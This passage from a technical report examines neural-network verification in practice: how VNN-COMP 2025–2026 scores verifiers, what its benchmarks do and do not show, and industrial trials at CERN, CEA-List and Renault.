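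None of these studies reports that the network it checked carried users' traffic, so all of them are at the first stage of use. The networks in whiRL also differed from the originals. Aurora's developers had used a smooth activation function that Marabou doesn't support, so whiRL's version uses ReLUs and had to be retrained. Pensieve normally chooses a bit rate at random according to its probabilities, but whiRL's version always takes the most likely one. Both Verily and Dethise and colleagues checked networks from Pensieve's developers, but those were research models too.

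## What the yearly verification competition shows about readiness

In most of the studies so far, researchers tried one or two verifiers on networks they chose themselves. Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many verifiers on the same problems, some of which come from power grids, computer systems, roads, medicine and control. α,β-CROWN won again at the seventh edition, in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

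How useful these percentages are to an engineer depends on where the cases come from and how the organisers decide whether an answer is right.

### Rules and scoring

A benchmark is a set of related cases. Every network uses the ONNX file format, and every property uses VNN-LIB. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three equally priced machines, two with a graphics processor and one with more CPU cores. The time limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours, for example six cases of one hour each or 100 cases of 3.6 minutes each.

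In both 2025 and 2026, a tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for a timeout. There was no bonus for speed. In 2026, NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 cases in one benchmark, but its 86 wrong answers brought its total to −3,270 points, which counts as a score of zero.

The organisers then give the best tool on each benchmark a score of 100 and scale the others to match, so a tool can score 100 without solving every case. On 60 image-classification cases chosen to be hard, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 63%.

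For most cases, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, every claimed proof counts as correct, even if it is false. On one image benchmark in 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition could not establish whether the extra proofs were right.

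Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings for 2025, for reasons explained below. The table gives the top seven places in the main track, with scores from the first ranking.

| Place | 2025 | Score (out of 1,600) | 2026 | Score (out of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 |
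| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | NNV | 1,149.5 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | CORA | 1,055.5 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | Bright | 1,000.5 |

Seven tools appeared in the 2025 results and thirteen appeared in the 2026 results. Marabou, which researchers used in many of the robot and computer-network studies, was not entered in either year.

### Benchmarks from outside aviation

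The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did in 2026 on eight benchmarks that involve a practical use outside aviation, with PyRAT's share for comparison. The time limits are averages, and some are approximate.

| Benchmark | Cases | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf (grid dispatch) | 69 | 600 s | 62 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video) | 194 | 111 s | 194 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
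| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 | 2% |
| safeNLP (chatbot questions) | 1,080 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 | 97% |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 12 | 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 | 92% |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 80 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 | 10% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 100 s | 34 | 16 | 0 | 98% |
| MetaRoom (indoor robot camera) | 100 | 209 s | 93 | 6 | 1 | 98% |

**Grid dispatch.** Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the ml4acopf benchmark. Its networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and predict solutions to the AC dispatch problem. Each network has a second part that calculates how far the prediction breaks the rules on power balance, line flows, generator output or voltage. A tool has to prove that the violation stays below a threshold while demand varies around a case with a known solution. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of the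 69 cases in 2025 and 68 in 2026. The time limits add up to 11.5 hours, nearly twice the official maximum.

This success rate is far better than the earlier dispatch studies would suggest, but the thresholds don't come from a grid operator. The proposers adjusted them, along with the size of the demand changes, until a simple gradient attack no longer found a violation. That makes sense for a contest, because cases that an attack solves at once are a poor test of the verifiers. For a grid, though, a proof only shows that the violation stays below a number chosen to make the case difficult. The six counterexamples are more informative, because an engineer who relied on the simple attack would have missed a violation in about 9% of the cases.

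**Databases and video.** The α,β-CROWN team proposed NN4Sys with researchers at Northeastern University. Some of its networks choose the quality of streamed video, as Pensieve does, and others estimate how many records a database query will return. A third group, learned indexes, predicts where in a database a record is stored. For these, the tool must prove a limit on the prediction error. If the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, the database has to search only about 200 places to find any record. For the other two groups, the properties also include monotonicity.

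A real learned index is often a tree of networks, in which the first network selects which of several others will make the prediction. The tools either didn't support this selection step or made it inconvenient to handle, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. The proofs apply to this replacement, not to the tree that a database would use. α,β-CROWN also proved all 194 cases in both years, so none of them has a counterexample, and a broken tool that always answered "proved" would have scored 100.

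**Traffic signs.** Eraşcu and Postovan of the West University of Timisoara trained three networks to recognise road signs. The networks have about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of which can only be +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The property is local robustness, tested around three images per network at five sizes of change, which gives 45 cases from nine images. No tool proved robustness in any case in either year. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. The 80% in the results is therefore the share of cases in which α,β-CROWN showed that the network failed.

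**Chatbot questions.** Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar proposed the safeNLP benchmark. Half of it concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other half concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A small network with 128 ReLUs then sorts the sentence into one of two classes, so that other software can screen a question before the chatbot answers. For each property, the researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and require the network to classify every point in the box correctly.

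α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 cases within 20 seconds each, and 61% of them turned out to be violations. The results don't separate the medical half from the other. A violation is also hard to interpret, because most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence that a patient could type. In the other direction, a proof doesn't cover a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

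**Control.** Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP checks networks on their own, while the ARCH competition checks them in a closed loop with the machine they control. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks include the loop by building a model of the machine into the network. In cersyve, from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, a network marks out a safe region, and the tool must prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that the machine never leaves it. Clement and colleagues proved the same for their race car. In LSNC-ReLU, from the α,β-CROWN team, the tool must prove the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the proof applies to the approximation.

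These systems have only two to six inputs, and the cersyve properties cover the whole range of states. Three tools solved every cersyve case. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 LSNC-ReLU cases, and no other tool solved more than nine.

**Indoor cameras.** MetaRoom shows that a high success rate can depend on a tiny input region. Its networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves, and several tools solved 99% of the cases. But the movements covered are very small, and its proposers give a shift of 0.01 mm and a turn of 0.00025° as examples. Durand and colleagues tried far larger movements on the competition's traffic-sign networks and certified no cases.

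### Who picks the problems

Teams that enter a tool also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the main track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the rest go into an extended track with its own ranking. In 2025 the vote left ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU and the traffic-sign benchmark out of the main track, so the tools' performance on them didn't affect the main ranking. Teams have a reason to prefer benchmarks that their tools can handle, and only α,β-CROWN solved any LSNC-ReLU or traffic-sign cases that year. In 2026 all three moved into the main track although most of the entrants still couldn't solve them, so the voters don't seem to have considered only their own scores.

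Many of the problems also come from the competitors. Of the 23 benchmarks in the 2026 report, 13 have a proposer from a team that entered a tool, and seven of those come from the α,β-CROWN team. Several organisers compete too. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts so others can check them. But researchers who build verifiers will naturally propose problems that are interesting to verify, which may not be the ones a grid operator or a hospital needs solved.

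Developers can also prepare their tools for the competition's problems. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the tools' final scripts. Each benchmark includes a program that draws the exact cases at random, so these may be new, but the teams know what kind of case to expect and can adjust their settings to suit it. An engineer with a new network doesn't have developers tuning the tool for it in advance. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, but most other tools need it.

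SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, gives an idea of the results a non-specialist could expect. It uses only a gradient search and straight-line bounds, and never splits a problem into cases. It solved 46% of the main track overall, with 76% on safeNLP but only 25% on ml4acopf (power grids) and 13% on NN4Sys (computer systems). On those last two benchmarks, most of the winner's success depends on more advanced methods.

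### When the same counterexample gives two answers

Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added, and different processors can add a network's terms in different orders. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000005 to 1 gives 1, because the format has no room for the extra digits, and adding it again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers together first, and then adding their sum to 1, gives about 1.00000012. If the property is that an output never exceeds 1, only the second order violates it.

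In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier editions, so they published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counted only if the output broke the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers reran the network. In the second, the output could fall short of breaking it by up to a millionth.

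The overall ranking hardly changed, with NNV and nnenum trading fifth and sixth place, but some individual results changed completely. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and answers "proved" if the highest and lowest outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, 382 of its "proved" answers counted as correct under the first rule and as wrong under the second, and its score fell from 64 to zero. On ml4acopf it came second under both rules, because no rival produced counterexamples to its 54 "proved" answers, so a company choosing a verifier from that table could have picked a tool whose "proved" answers are not proofs.

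Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, is meant to catch faulty verifiers. In 2025 its designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 cases, and α,β-CROWN reported one for every case. CORA claimed to prove 18 of these properties and NeuralSAT 12. Both earned points for these answers under the first rule and lost points under the second. The designers consider any proof in this benchmark a likely sign of a bug, so the stricter check on counterexamples rewarded proofs that were probably false.

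The organisers changed the rule for 2026, so a counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software. If the output clearly breaks the property, any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points, and so does a proof that the property holds.

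This appears to have happened in the cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 cases and Vibecheck found counterexamples for 17, so at least one case must have received both answers, yet neither tool lost any points. For a real car, the disagreement would matter little if the engineers had left a margin, for instance by proving a gap of 10.1 m when they need 10 m. It matters more for a property without a margin. PyRAT's developers say that their tool allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but the network in a product may run on a different chip.

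Tools also give wrong answers for reasons other than rounding. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while the organisers found none from Vibecheck. A new tool, Agate, gave 955, which its developer blames mainly on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they could lead a user to deploy an unsafe network, whereas the user can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network once.

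### The organisers' case and their remedies

According to its website, VNN-COMP aims to advance the field through standard benchmarks, collaboration and good practice. Kaulen and colleagues add that common formats and automatic installation should make it easier for practitioners to try several verifiers on their own problems. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is some evidence of this. It shows users of the company's engineering software how to run the winning tool on a competition benchmark. The software has included the example since its first 2026 release, though the example uses the benchmark's aircraft networks rather than users' own.

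The competition also shows whether good results depend on a single tool. The second-best tool on NN4Sys solved 62% of the cases in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Such comparisons are rough because the organisers draw new cases and have changed the checks, so Kaulen and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks to track progress from year to year. They also want less tuning, a mode in which tools process many cases together, and known answers where a benchmark's designers can supply them. In the long run they would require each tool to back its proofs with a checkable certificate, as Marabou already does for some runs, which would deal directly with false proofs. The 2026 report lists all of these again as future ideas.

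One improvement in 2026 was a new version of the property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe several networks at once, or several copies of one network. Researchers need this for checks like the one on glucose forecasts, which compares two insulin doses. It might also let the designers of NN4Sys describe their original tree, if the tools can process it. Every benchmark in the main track came in both the new and old formats, and tools used the old one when they didn't support something in the new one. The cruise-control benchmark came only in the new format and ran in the extended track, where five of the thirteen tools solved at least some of it.

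### Benchmarks from companies

None of these remedies would bring in more networks from industry. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, and the organisers had received descriptions of 23. Only one of the 23 was listed as proposed by a company, Collins Aerospace. It supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, which it presents as a realistic use for future avionics. One of the seven benchmarks without a description also carries the company's name. No benchmark outside aviation is listed as coming from a company, and no networks in the 23 descriptions are described as being in service.

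The Collins benchmark described here was also among the easiest. Seven tools solved all 62 of its cases in 2026, which suggests that current verifiers can easily handle at least some networks designed for industry.

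## What companies and public bodies report about their own use

Companies can use exact verifiers without entering a competition, so the shortage of industrial benchmarks doesn't show how much industry relies on these tools. Accounts from the organisations that run or sell the systems would be better evidence. They describe three kinds of involvement that are easy to confuse: paying for a verifier's development, trying it on a company's own network, and making a network's release depend on the verifier's result. Only the third would show that verification determines which networks go into service.

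### A cooling-tower controller at CERN

The most detailed account comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) needs a constant supply of cooled water, which comes from towers that spray hot water through moving air. A controller sets the fan speed and chooses one of three modes: ventilation, with the fan on; showering, with the fan off; or bypass, which skips the spraying. It has to keep the water temperature within strict limits while using as little energy as possible.

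Model predictive control (MPC) suits this task. At each step, it uses a model of the towers to predict the water temperature and solves an optimisation problem to find the best settings. But this can take more memory and computing power than there is on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the kind of rugged computer that runs most industrial plants. CERN's engineers therefore planned to replace MPC with a neural network that imitates it, much as the dispatch networks imitate optimal power flow.

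Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, checked a preliminary version of this network. It takes three temperatures as input and has four hidden layers of 8 ReLUs each. They used the exact verifier nnenum, the general SMT solver Z3, and PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking PLC programs. The table gives times in seconds, and the first two rows are averages.

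| Question | Answer | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network choose each mode? | Yes | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 |
| Can the fan speed fall in each of four ranges? | Yes | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 |
| In ventilation mode, can the fan run outside 60–100%? | Yes | 2,469 | 1,049 | – |
| Can the network leave ventilation mode when all temperatures rise? | Yes | 144 | 727 | under 1 |
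| Can the probability of a mode come out negative? | No | 11 | – | – |
| Can a slight change in temperature change the mode? | Yes | 3,517 | 2,820 | – |

The engineers wanted a "yes" in the first two rows, because a mode that the network can never choose would suggest a design error. A "yes" in the last row is unavoidable, because any controller with several modes has to switch between them somewhere. The third and fourth rows show unwanted behaviour. The researchers replayed a counterexample for the fan speed in Siemens' PLC simulator and confirmed that the fault was real.

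The fifth question covers both the network and the code around it. The program uses exponentials to turn the scores for the three modes into probabilities. Exponentials are always positive, so a negative result would mean that a number had grown too large for the PLC's format. Only PLCverif could check this, because it analyses the program that would run in the plant.

The paper's text credits nnenum with the fan-speed counterexample, but its results table lists nnenum as unable to check that property. The printed code also uses different numbers for ventilation mode in the fan-speed and rising-temperature checks. Unless that is a misprint, one of these checks concerned the wrong mode.

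The fastest tool, nnenum, was also the hardest to apply. The researchers had to translate the network by hand, leave out the probabilities, and split the network in two because the tool accepted only one output. After the split, they could no longer check mode and fan speed together. They also tried α,β-CROWN, which regularly wins the competition, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

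PLCverif's checks add up to almost 13 hours. But the researchers had limited the temperatures to steps of 0.1 degrees, which leaves only 273,921 combinations, and a simple program tested all of them in 288 seconds. Testing was a complete check at that resolution, but it would soon become impractical with more inputs. With a fourth temperature that had 100 possible values, the test would take eight hours. Unlike this test, nnenum also covers the values between the steps.

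Lopez-Miguel and colleagues concluded that engineers should use PLCverif as far as possible, switch to a specialised verifier when PLCverif becomes too slow, and confirm the results in a simulator. They hoped further checks would help them find a network that satisfies the properties, but left for later the question of how to use counterexamples to improve the network. The network is at the second stage of use because CERN designed it for its own plant. The code is public in *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), so others can repeat the checks.

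### What CERN put into service instead

The network was still not in service when Fink and Fernández Adiego described the project in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (2023). Their slides are dated 2023 but list a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, so they are probably from 2024. Fink and Fernández Adiego don't say whether the counterexamples caused the delay. The researchers had called the network preliminary before they checked it, so CERN might have held it back anyway.

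CERN has meanwhile saved energy in other ways. The LHC's cooling towers have run an optimised controller since 2020, according to *Controls Optimization, a cost-effective strategy for energy savings in industrial plants!*. CERN's *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (2023) reports that MPC itself went into service in September 2023 on one of two air-handling units in an LHC building. There, MPC seems to run outside the PLC and send it commands, which avoids the PLC's memory limits. If the same arrangement works for the cooling towers, CERN has less need for the neural network.

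Safety standards are another obstacle. Fink, Adiego and colleagues noted in their 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, that the process industry's main standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks. Newer standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. The review describes a proposed procedure in which engineers would turn a safety requirement into a formal property, check whether the network satisfies it, and deploy the network only if it does. CERN was only about to start applying the new standards.

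### A network that CERN does use

CERN's operators already use another neural network to help align bent crystals in the LHC. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but only if each one is at exactly the right angle. To find that angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. The convolutional network estimates from a sliding window of these readings whether the crystal is aligned, and the operators use its output to choose the region for fine adjustment.

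*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tested whether realistic noise could change the network's answers. It used gradient attacks rather than an exact verifier, mainly because the software subtracts the average from each window of readings and divides by the standard deviation before passing the result to the network. Both numbers depend on the readings, so a verifier would have to handle squares, square roots and division as well as the network.

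Leaving that step out gives misleading answers. Subtracting the average turns readings of 1, 2 and 3 into −1, 0 and 1. An attack on the network alone might change the last value to 1.1, but no set of readings could produce −1, 0 and 1.1, because their average is not zero. In one such test, only 9.5% of the 296 test windows appeared robust. The figure rose to 76.7% when the researchers ran the attack tool's supposed counterexamples through the full software. A verifier applied to the network alone could raise the same kind of false alarm.

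With the full software included in the attack, 79.4% of the windows kept their class under the expected noise, and 39.2% did under twice that noise. Retraining on the counterexamples raised these figures to 86.2% and 57.8%, and accuracy on clean data rose from 93.9% to 94.3%. An attack can miss counterexamples, so the true robustness may be lower. The researchers compared the original and retrained versions on recorded data, which doesn't show that the retrained version replaced the one in use.

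They also found noise that hid a correct alignment across several consecutive windows. This matters more than a single wrong answer because operators look for trends. Operators have to run an extra scan after a missed alignment, but a false alignment can leave the crystal at a poor angle. They normally align the crystals with low-intensity beams, which limits the risk.

### PyRAT and its industrial partners

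The French research institute CEA-List has developed the verifier PyRAT since 2019. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) that it encloses a network's values in zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −2 to 2. A zonotope represents x by the same unknown ε in both places, so it gives ε − ε = 0. If the enclosure is still too loose, PyRAT can split the problem into cases. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks.

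CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* mentions two industrial uses of PyRAT outside aviation. One was a "safety assessment" of the engineering company Technip Energies' network for detecting anomalies on offshore drilling platforms. The other, for the carmaker Renault, concerned the robustness of a network that inspects welds from photographs. These are trials on company networks, or at least on company problems. But CEA-List gives each a single line, without the exact property, network size, running time or result, so it is unclear whether PyRAT ran to a complete answer or stopped at an approximate bound.

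CEA-List describes PyRAT as "already deployed in industrial use cases". This means that companies have used the verifier, but not necessarily that the networks it checked are in service or had to pass its checks.

Technip Energies was also a development partner. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs guaranteed* (2022) says that the institute was working with the company, and through a programme called Confiance.ai, to make PyRAT faster and more accurate on high-definition images. A development partner has its own reasons to supply a test case, so its use of PyRAT is weaker evidence of demand than an outside customer's purchase would be.

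### Confiance.ai and the weld inspectors

Confiance.ai was a French programme in which companies and research institutes developed methods for trustworthy industrial AI, with government money from the France 2030 investment plan. Renault, one of its members, supplied the weld-inspection problem. Cameras on the production line photograph each weld, and a network classifies it as normal or defective. In the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a contest based on this problem, entrants design a system that assists an operator and reduces the number of images they have to check.

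The clearest statement about a company's plans comes from CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, which says Renault was planning to make a testing tool called AIMOS part of its quality control. AIMOS compared several weld-inspection models on increasingly blurry images and ranked them by how stable their answers were. The ranking could have influenced which model Renault used, but AIMOS is not an exact verifier. It tests only a sample of changes to the images and proves nothing about the changes it doesn't test.

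The programme's guidance helps explain why testing came first. In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues advise companies to start with formal verification, to use attacks if the network or its input is too large for that, and to retrain the network if the attacks succeed. Photographs of welds give a network far more input values than a cooling tower's three temperatures, so networks that read them are likely to need testing with attacks.

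*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the testing procedure in more detail. The engineer chooses a disturbance, such as blur, and a limit on how much the model's performance may change. If the model narrowly fails, the engineer may reduce the blur until it passes. This is a reasonable way to find out how much blur a model tolerates. But almost any model can pass at some level of blur, so a test used to decide on release needs a level fixed in advance, based on what the factory's cameras produce.

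Stellantis, another carmaker, describes a collaboration on driver-assistance systems that included theoretical work on formal validation in IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle*. IRT SystemX is a French research institute that took part in the Confiance.ai programme. Its plans for building on the programme include work on newer forms of AI such as large language models (IRT SystemX, 2025), which are much harder to verify exactly than the networks in these trials.

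### Public funding for power-grid research

The EU project AI-EFFECT, which concerns testing AI for energy systems, helped fund work by Giraud and colleagues on neural networks that dispatch generators. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* also credits a European Research Council grant. The money paid for better training and verification methods, which the researchers tried on public model grids. The funding shows that public funders are interested in verification, but not that a grid operator has tried it on one of its own neural networks.

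### What unpublished results could hide

A search of documents from CERN, CEA-List and Confiance.ai found no case outside aviation in which an organisation released or withheld a network because of an exact verifier's result. The search did not cover AI-EFFECT's publications or documents from grid operators and carmakers, which may describe such cases.

Even a wider search could easily miss uses of exact verification, because companies seldom publish internal test results. Awadid and Robert say that they evaluated their procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry, but that confidentiality prevents them from sharing the details. If ten companies had each used an exact verifier to decide on a release, and each had a 5% chance of saying so in public, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them did. A search also found no authorised medical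 device with a proof from an exact verifier, but it could have missed some for the same reason.

Silence from a verifier's developer is somewhat stronger evidence. CEA-List wants to show that PyRAT is useful, and a release decision that depended on it would be good publicity. But CEA-List might need the customer's permission to mention it, and a customer whose network had failed would have little reason to agree. Audi's standby steering network is a partial exception. Researchers published a property they could not prove for it, but this was part of a research study, not a test for release.

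CERN's cooling-tower neural network is the best-documented case, perhaps mainly because CERN, as a public laboratory, has fewer reasons for secrecy than a carmaker. Companies may do similar verification without publishing it.
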